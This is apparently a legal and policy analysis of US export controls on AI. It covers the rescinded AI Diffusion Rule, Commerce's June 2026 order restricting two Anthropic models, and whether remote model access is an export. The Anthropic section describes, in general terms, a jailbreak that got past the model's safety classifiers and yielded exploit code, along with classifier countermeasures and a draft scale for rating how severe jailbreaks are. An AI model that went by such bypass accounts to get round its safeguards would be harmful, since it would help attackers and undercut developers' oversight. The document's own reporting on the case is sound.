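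| November 19, 2026 | BIS formally removes most of the rule, including 4E091 |

The rule's separate effective and compliance dates have also caused confusion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes the rule as due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but that was only the compliance date.

Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping it would help the United States maintain its global dominance in AI. Its announcement left the rule's status unclear. Commerce said on the web page that it had announced a rescission, but in the attached document, dated a day earlier, it said that it had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

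Progress toward a formal repeal was slow. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's published agenda listed BIS's plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace it with something simpler. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, according to the same publication's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), whose writer did not know why.

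Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether Commerce's announcement was subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect. Commerce argued that it had only begun a rulemaking and had made no final decision. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal, but found that the decision to stop enforcing the rule was final and applied to everyone, so Commerce had to send Congress a report on it. GAO also said the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it.

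The decision had little practical force because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But it meant that a developer that sent covered weights to India in the summer of 2025 formally needed a license, even though BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the requirement. BIS would have struggled to justify a penalty after that promise, but a cautious company might still have worried that a later administration would take a different view.

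### Chinese-owned buyers abroad

The larger problem concerned the November 2023 license requirement for chips going to Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad. This requirement was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. The part covering less powerful chips stayed in section 744.23.

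After Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter could be fairly sure that it needed a license to sell a weaker chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Switzerland, but less sure that it needed one to sell a stronger chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered the restriction on Chinese-headquartered buyers, because that restriction was older than the rule.

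This is a sensible account of what BIS probably meant in 2025, but exporters could not easily have found it in the announcement. GAO had described the same announcement 19 days earlier as a "blanket non-enforcement policy." An exporter facing a penalty for a sale during that year could argue that it had no fair warning. BIS would answer that the company should have asked before assuming that the end of a new restriction allowed it to ignore an older one.

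The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had to consider chips already installed, because data centers that knowingly kept running unlawfully exported chips would have been at risk themselves. BIS said that "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice." Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, pointed out that BIS had not defined "bona fide operators" or said when further notice might come. An operator signing a five-year contract therefore could not count on the permission lasting.

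### What survives

In November 2026, BIS removed entry 4E091 and the worldwide license requirement for chips, along with several license exceptions. Without that entry, the product rule for weights and the warning to cloud providers no longer apply to anything.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of the product rule for advanced chips made abroad and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which helps chip companies run international supply chains. As BIS wrote it in 2025, ACM lets a private company receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such products if the company is located outside Macau and the D:5 countries and has no headquarters or ultimate parent there. The company may not use the chips to train AI models, and the finished products must go to customers outside the restricted countries.

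BIS can still restrict exports of unpublished weights after the removal. Weights that match no other entry on the control list are now EAR99, so a developer can send them to most countries without a license unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. BIS can also require a license by letter. Commerce had already restricted two of Anthropic's models that way in June 2026, when 4E091 was still in the regulations but nobody was enforcing it.

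## What happened when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful AI model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before providing either one to any foreign person. By the end of that evening, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

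Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore equipped Fable with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. It set them to block many harmless requests as well.

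According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before its release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the release. Any such approval had no legal force, because President Trump's June 2 executive order had created only a voluntary arrangement for cooperating on new models.

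### Ninety minutes on a Friday

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials had reason to take the warning seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that on Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

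Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had never mentioned a national security threat before.

Accounts differ on when the 90-minute deadline applied. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* says it was for complying with Lutnick's letter, while Fortune's later reconstruction places it before the export controls. Fortune's sequence is more likely, because Anthropic says the letter took effect immediately.

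The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Lutnick required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He explained how to apply, set no end date and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." He did not mention Amazon or cybersecurity. Commerce kept the letter private, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

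### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, and it said it had no reliable way to verify that in real time. Even a passport would not always have shown whether a user was a foreign person under the EAR, because the term excludes foreign citizens with green cards.

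Anthropic risked large penalties if it guessed wrong about which users were foreign. If a court counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 10,000 of them would expose the company to civil penalties of about $3.7 billion ($374,474 × 10,000). Lutnick gave Anthropic no notice. With a few weeks' notice, it might have built a service for verified Americans.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that keeping such employees away from a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

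A license application was unlikely to bring the models back quickly, because BIS presumes denial under section 744.22. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost every day.

### June 26: Mythos returns to a list of partners

Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos before the one on Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that he was satisfied with the safeguards for "certain trusted partners." Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos to these institutions, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick left the restriction on Fable in place.

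Officials probably found Mythos easier to release because they could check a list of institutions, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

Anthropic had never needed a license to serve an American company's American staff. But a large company usually employs some foreigners, and Anthropic could not easily keep them out of an account their colleagues were using, so in practice the list determined which American organizations got the model.

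### June 30: the withdrawal and its terms

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He announced on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). ECRA has a procedure for licensing an AI model's export but none for approving the model, so his wording suggests that the talks had become a review of the product.

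Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide on July 1. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Lutnick's June 30 letter records three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The company promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

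- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on threats before publishing them.
- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for testing.
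- **Common standards.** It will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all leading developers.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation on testing. Neither list gives the government a veto over a release, and Anthropic did not say what would happen if it broke a promise. Commerce has little need for such terms because it can send another letter as suddenly as it sent the first.

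Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A common scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about whether it mattered.

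### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited the emerging-technology power in section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and BIS's power under section 744.22(b) of the EAR to require a license for specific exports that might reach military-intelligence users. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

Lawyers found the military-intelligence section an odd choice. It concerns specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered a bank in London, a law office in Toronto and an Indian engineer at Anthropic's offices. The essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but considered a worldwide license requirement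 on these grounds unprecedented.

The government could answer that nobody knows who is behind an online account. A Chinese intelligence officer could open one in London, or pay someone in Toronto to do it, so any foreign user might be a route for diversion. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a product sold to the public online. But the same officer could recruit an American, whom the order did not restrict. Accepting the argument would also make the section's list of countries and its reference to "specific" exports almost meaningless. The H20 letter of April 2025 had already relied on a similarly broad reading of "a certain end-user."

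Section 4817 suits a worldwide order better, because Congress required controls on embargoed countries at a minimum and set no maximum. But Congress also required an interagency process, with public comment, to identify the technology to be controlled. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that Commerce had held no interagency review and had not needed one.

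Commerce may have cited both provisions because section 744.22 allows a letter without consultation and section 4817 allows a control without geographic limits. A court would still have to accept that Commerce can combine them to do what neither clearly permits alone. Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and most of the order's practical effect depended on treating it as one.

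#### Why Commerce did not use 4E091

In June 2026, the control list still contained an entry for model weights, 4E091. The Harvard Law Review essay treated the entry as gone because BIS had "rescinded" the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) more accurately described the entry as unenforced.

Lutnick apparently did not rely on entry 4E091. Mayer Brown's account of his legal grounds does not include it, and he identified the models by name. Using 4E091 would have embarrassed an administration that had disowned the AI Diffusion Rule. It would also have achieved less, because the entry did not restrict the use of a model through an app and BIS had exempted most foreign employees of American companies. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or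 source code, as controlled technology.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety.

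Anthropic said on the night of the order that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30, the company said that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned.

The best evidence for Anthropic's view is its later finding that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and many of them said they regularly used other models for security audits. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that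 both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Officials could reasonably worry that someone who had got past one safeguard would soon get past others. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable by June 30.

The underlying disagreement was about what should justify a shutdown. As Anthropic pointed out, no leading developer could keep a new model on the market if any successful bypass were enough. If a bypass must also give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, the published evidence against Fable was weak.

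### Safety measure or punishment?

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad when the letter arrived. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic.

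Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected the government of targeting the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is hard to reconcile with a policy based only on what a model can do.

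In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness". Five days later, Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) quoted the president as saying that the company had "behaved very responsibly" after the order.

According to Semafor, another possible reason was that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. This concern fits the military-intelligence section much better than a flaw in Fable does, but it would not explain why the order covered Fable's customers in every country.

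The restriction seems more likely to have been a hurried decision than a planned reprisal. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The government lifted the controls within 18 days, and the published terms did not require the company to give up its position on military uses. The earlier quarrel may still have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances over the phone.

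Anthropic did not object to a government having the power to stop a release. In an essay days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed it to be unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic said the June order met none of the company's standards for a fair process.

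### Who bore the costs

Anthropic said the shutdown affected a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. TechSpot reported that Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government and said each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. The order came weeks after Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

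Cybersecurity defenders lost the models too. In an open letter, the experts called the ban "dangerous" and argued that it was harming efforts to protect the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). The models later returned, but the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, because a programmer looking for a weakness in her own code can look very much like an attacker. CyberScoop expected the classifier to make Fable harder to use for defense.

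The order gave allied governments no special status. Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, and European officials expressed frustration at depending on decisions made in Washington.

### OpenAI's staged release

On the day Lutnick cleared Mythos for selected institutions, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do and limited the release at their request. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users.

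Both companies therefore ended the day with a powerful model available only to customers acceptable to the government. OpenAI had agreed to this restriction before releasing its model, without a public license requirement, so it did not have to withdraw a working product from existing users. It called the arrangement a short-term step toward broader availability and said such government reviews were not sustainable.

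OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, but the company had just watched Commerce force its main rival to withdraw a product. An informal request puts more pressure on a developer when officials have recently shown what they can do if a developer refuses. Such a request also leaves less for a court to examine, because a company that agrees to wait has received no order.

### What Commerce has done since

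Four House members asked Lutnick in a June letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether he planned to send equivalent letters to other developers. No letter to another developer appears to have become public since, but this is weak evidence that none was sent, because such letters are usually secret.

Gizmodo cited a report in June that officials were discussing a more permanent system of federal control over AI models based on export laws. The June 2 executive order separately gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Such a process could alert developers earlier to the government's concerns, but it would not by itself settle when BIS may restrict a model by letter.

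Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc and transactional. Lutnick's explanation in September was that Anthropic had done what officials asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). When asked whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic." The remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November covers advanced chips and servers, not models that customers use over the internet.

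## Is using a model over the internet an export?

When a customer in London sends a question to a hosted model, the question travels to a server, perhaps in Oregon, and an answer comes back as text. The model weights stay on the server. Commerce's June 2026 letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting two models. That requirement could block this customer's access to those models only if the exchange exported the model or something else the letter covered.

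The law treats customers abroad differently from foreign customers inside the United States. For a customer in London, Commerce must identify a "shipment or transmission" of an item out of the country. For a French citizen in Boston without a green card, it must identify a deemed export, meaning a release of technology or source code. Lutnick relied on both grounds, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

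Commerce could stop Anthropic from copying its weights to foreign data centers, whether or not a customer's use of the model over the internet is an export. To restrict people abroad who use a model on a server in Oregon, the government needs a further argument. It could claim that access releases the model, that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, or that access lets a user copy the model's abilities.

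### Whether access releases the model

The Bureau of Industry and Security recognizes two kinds of release in section 734.15 of the EAR: a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or someone passes technology or source code to that person in speech or writing. Either way, the technology or code itself has to reach the person. A Fable user saw a text box and replies, but never the weights, the architecture or the source code.

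The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access by definition reveals nothing. Even a brief look at equipment may not count as a release. Three commenters worried that the regulation did not make the point about potential access explicit enough, but BIS thought extra words would only complicate the text. The point therefore appears only in the agency's explanation of the rule, which BIS could abandon more easily than the rule itself. However, the word "reveals" in the definition supports BIS's reading.

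BIS has written a broader rule for certain encryption software. A company exports that software merely by making it available for transfer to people abroad, for example on a website, unless it takes adequate precautions. BIS would have had little need for this rule if potential access already counted as an export. Even this rule concerns software that people abroad can download, not software that stays on the seller's server.

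Deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, which weakens the release argument. A company can give the French citizen in Boston object code to run as often as she likes without making a deemed export, so it is hard to see why letting her use a copy she never receives would be one. The exclusion doesn't apply to the London customer, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export of software. It may not cover weights either, since BIS classified them as technology in 2025.

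The government has a better textual argument in a provision that BIS added in December 2024. Under section 734.19, a "software key" that lets someone use a program needs the same authorization as the program. Customers often identify themselves to a hosted model with a code called an API key, and Commerce could argue that giving one to a foreigner requires whatever license the model requires. But BIS also calls these "software license keys", and the provision is worded as if the seller also exports or transfers the software. That wording fits a code that unlocks a program on the customer's own computer better than it fits a login for an online service. According to Mayer Brown's account of his legal grounds, Lutnick did not cite the provision.

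The release argument does hold for some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein considered weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the actual technology. An engineer who opens and studies the weights file has received that technology, but a colleague who only uses the model through a chat window is in the same position as a customer.

### What BIS told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered similar services long before Fable. It told a company in an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

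BIS also considered who exports the results when a customer abroad downloads them from the server. It said the provider is ordinarily not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But a foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR require an exporter to be in the United States, so results could apparently leave the country without anyone being the legal exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the opinion's logic a bit at odds with normal export concepts.

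In a January 2011 opinion, BIS extended this reasoning to a cloud company's foreign network administrators. The company does not export its customers' data, so it needs no deemed export licenses for foreign staff who can access the data. An AI developer cannot safely rely on this opinion for foreign staff who handle its own weights, because it would be sharing its own technology.

The closest precedent for a hosted model is *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It concerned an online store whose customers ran programs on American servers without downloading them. A BIS official wrote that the user sends data and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. Even foreign government agencies could use certain restricted encryption programs this way without a license.

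A prompt and a reply fit that description well. But the official added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not say when. The opinion protects a provider against the claim that it exported its program, but not the claim that it exported information in the reply.

DeButts (2014) wrote that the three opinions completed the explanation of how online software companies could serve foreign customers without export authorization. Latham & Watkins says the 2014 opinion let the industry grow rapidly, but cautions that each opinion depends on its specific facts and that BIS never meant the three as a complete set of rules. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, when Lutnick treated remote access as a release.

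BIS said more generally in its 2016 rule that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. The exceptions are Americans' help with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, and servicing an item involved in a violation. BIS encouraged companies to contact it if they thought any government action contradicted this. The Treasury Department restricts some cloud-based services to Russia, but under a different statute, IEEPA.

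Congress used similar definitions in ECRA two years later, which suggests that it accepted BIS's understanding of them. The government's best reply is that Congress wrote in the statute that "export" *includes* shipments and releases, so the list may be incomplete. In the EAR, however, BIS wrote that "export" *means* the listed acts. Commerce would have to change that regulation before relying on a broader meaning. It could do so without advance notice, but a letter to one company would not be enough.

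### Whether the answers are controlled technology

Rozenshtein avoids the problem of release by considering the model's answer instead of the model. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. If the regulations cover a program for conducting cyberattacks, and a model's answer gives a user instructions for building it, the user has received information that may be technology.

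An American engineer who emails a foreign client unpublished instructions for making a machine part exports technology, though this usually doesn't require a license. The same should be true if a model wrote the instructions. A finished program that a model writes and sends to London is software, so sending it is also an export.

To require a license for an answer, Commerce would have to show four things:

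- **The answer is technology or software.** Other information is outside the EAR, so a license requirement cannot cover a poem or a summary of a court case.
- **It is unpublished.** The EAR do not apply to information that is publicly available without restrictions on passing it on, and models often repeat such information.
- **It is necessary for a particular item.** Commerce must be able to say what the answer helps someone develop, produce or use.
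- **A license requirement applies.** Commerce needs either an entry on the control list or a notice to the provider.

The control list generally covers only technology that is "required" for a controlled item, which BIS defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the agency's example, a product is controlled only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C can bring it to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400, so only D and E are "required." By the same reasoning, a general programming lesson is not controlled merely because attackers need to know how to program, but an answer that supplies the missing step in a controlled attack tool might be.

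Commerce can avoid this test by sending a letter, which can cover items not on the control list, but Commerce would still have to identify the technology. Mayer Brown noted that Lutnick named no item that the Anthropic models were needed to develop, produce or use. The Harvard essay adds that he restricted the models themselves rather than their answers, and that an answer nobody has requested yet is at most potentially accessible.

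The government could respond that nobody can tell in advance which answers would be exports. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend partly on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. Even if the safeguards were weak, a lawyer in Toronto who uses Fable to summarize contracts receives no technology, so the ban would restrict many exchanges outside Commerce's jurisdiction in order to prevent a few that fall within it.

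A developer might also cite the 2009 opinion to argue that the customer, not the provider, is responsible for results that leave the country. That defense is weaker for a model than for rented computing power. The company in the 2009 case could not see what its customers were running, but an AI developer's own model generates the answer, and the developer can screen it.

If Commerce won this argument, the ruling would affect much more than cyberattacks. Customers often ask models for computer code, and each piece of unpublished code sent abroad would be an export of software. Most of these exports would need no license, but the developer would have to check whether customers were on the Entity List, much as a seller of ordinary software does.

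### Whether distillation turns access into a transfer

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that a customer who can reproduce what a model does has, in effect, received the model.

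The Harvard essay argues, by analogy to the object code rule, that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release. BIS does not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to source code, a difficult and inefficient process.

Distillation produces a new set of weights and leaves the original weights where they are. The new model may imitate the original closely in some tasks and badly in others. Distillation also requires far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so even if it did count as exporting the model, that would justify restricting only accounts that collect answers in bulk.

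If a laboratory is distilling a model, Commerce would do better to treat the model's answers as the export. The answers leave the country, and the laboratory uses them to develop an item, its own model. Commerce would have to show that unpublished information in the answers was necessary for that work, which might be difficult if the laboratory could have used another model instead. But it could send the provider a letter about that one laboratory without cutting off other users, if the case met the conditions of one of the sections that allow such letters.

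### Renting chips is a different case

Much of the argument about remote access concerns chips, and conclusions about access to chips do not fully apply to access to models. A company that rents chips runs its own program on its own data and keeps the results, which may be the weights of a new model. The provider supplies little besides computing power, so the 2009 opinion applies almost exactly.

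Someone who uses a hosted model relies on the provider's software and may receive information they did not have. There is therefore a stronger case for calling part of that exchange an export than for calling chip rental one, even though renting a large cluster may give a foreign developer a much more valuable capability.

When a model's weights are in a foreign country, a change of end user within that country counts as an in-country transfer. If Anthropic kept a copy of its weights in Frankfurt and opened the service to a new German customer, BIS could claim that the weights had a new end user and had therefore been transferred. Anthropic would answer that it was still the only user of the weights, and that the customer was using a service. BIS's argument fails for weights in Oregon because they are not in a foreign country.

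### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would remove most of these difficulties. The bill would add remote access to ECRA as a separate category alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would cover a foreign person who accesses an item through a network from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

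The bill would cover both the French citizen in Boston and the customer in London, as long as the server was in a different place from the user. It would apply to any item under US jurisdiction, which includes software and technology as well as chips. A hosted model would probably qualify, although a provider could argue that its customers access only a service, not the model's weights.

The House bill would also extend the power behind is-informed letters to remote access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. A letter to one company is not a regulation, so this requirement might not apply to an order like the one Anthropic received.

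The sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced a Senate companion bill with Ron Wyden in December 2025, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on American chips remotely, according to Latham & Watkins. The Senate version mentions access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or abusive surveillance. That wording fits a company renting a cluster of chips much better than a customer asking a chatbot questions.

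The bill has not become law. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current version went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill supports that reading but does not settle it, because a House vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The bill's wording is stronger evidence than the vote. In several places the bill would replace "export controls" with "controls," which suggests that its drafters thought remote access was something other than an export.

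### Which users Commerce can restrict now

For customers, the argument about outputs is the strongest of the three because the user receives something that the EAR may cover. It supports restricting particular answers, or particular users who are likely to seek them, but not banning every foreign customer. The table applies the arguments to different users of a model on an American server.

| User | Best argument for requiring a license | Strength |
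|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee who studies the weights | Release of technology | Strong, unless a court treats weights as object code |
| Customer abroad who gets unpublished instructions or code for a cyberattack tool | The answer is technology or software | Good, for that answer |
| Foreign customer in the United States who gets the same answer | The answer is technology or source code | Good, but object code is excluded |
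| Laboratory abroad that collects answers to train its own model | The answers are technology | Possible, if Commerce can show they were necessary |
| Customer abroad who summarizes contracts | Access releases the model | Weak |

For the most dangerous customers, Commerce may not need to show that an export occurred. BIS warned in 2009 that a provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist in making chemical or biological weapons, even when the service itself is not subject to the EAR. ECRA also allows controls on Americans' activities for foreign military, security or intelligence services. That power would have suited Lutnick's concern about military intelligence, but he cited section 744.22(b), which allows letters about exports, reexports and in-country transfers. He therefore had to treat ordinary use of the models as one of these.

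## Can export law reach training or deployment inside the United States?

Suppose a company trains an AI model in Texas, employs only U.S. citizens and sells access only to other Americans. ECRA gives Commerce almost no power to stop it, however dangerous the model may be. Most of the Act's controls apply only when an item leaves the United States, moves from one place abroad to another or reaches a foreign person. The main exception is that Americans may need a license to assist certain weapons programs or foreign military and intelligence services, even if they do all the work in Texas.

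Leading AI developers usually employ foreign researchers and serve customers abroad, and they may want to copy their models to foreign data centers. The Commerce Department can restrict some of these activities, and those restrictions can change what a developer does in the United States.

### When nothing leaves the country

The U.S. Code's section on the President's authority under ECRA provides for two kinds of control. The first covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Training a model in Texas with an all-American staff is none of these, because the developer sends nothing abroad and releases no technology to a foreign person.

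A deal between two Americans is not an in-country transfer either, because the U.S. Code limits that term to a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country." The term is meant to keep American items under control after they leave the United States. A Texas developer that turns a research model into a commercial product changes the model's end use, but the definition does not apply because the change happens in the United States.

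The 1979 Act that ECRA replaced defined "export" slightly more broadly. Its definition, in the U.S. Code (2014), included a transfer inside the United States if the sender knew or intended that the item would go on to an unauthorized recipient. It also included domestic transfers to an embassy or affiliate of a "controlled country." Congress left both clauses out of ECRA's definition. If an American hands a drive of model weights to a smuggler in Texas, prosecutors can still charge the American with aiding an unlawful export, but the handover itself no longer counts as an export.

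ECRA has one enforcement power with broader wording. Under the U.S. Code's list of the Secretary's powers, Commerce may "inspect, search, detain, or seize" items "in any form" that are subject to controls. The same clause covers ships, aircraft and other conveyances that officials believe are carrying unlawful exports. Read literally, the clause requires a link to a suspected export only for the conveyance, so the government might claim that it could seize a file of weights on a server in Oregon before anyone tried to send it abroad. A court would probably want some sign of an unlawful export first, because Congress gave Commerce this power so that it could carry out export controls. Constitutional limits on searches and seizures would also apply.

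Commerce can also demand information from Americans, but only what it needs to carry out the Act. It could easily justify asking where a developer stores its weights and which foreigners can see them, but would have more trouble justifying a demand for reports on every large training run. When BIS proposed such reports in 2024, it relied on another law, the Defense Production Act.

### Foreign researchers at American laboratories

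Commerce's most direct influence over AI training in the United States comes from its rules on deemed exports. A laboratory makes a deemed export whenever it shows a foreign researcher unpublished weights or source code. This seldom requires a license now, because weights that match no entry on the control list are classified as EAR99. Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, and its June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees.

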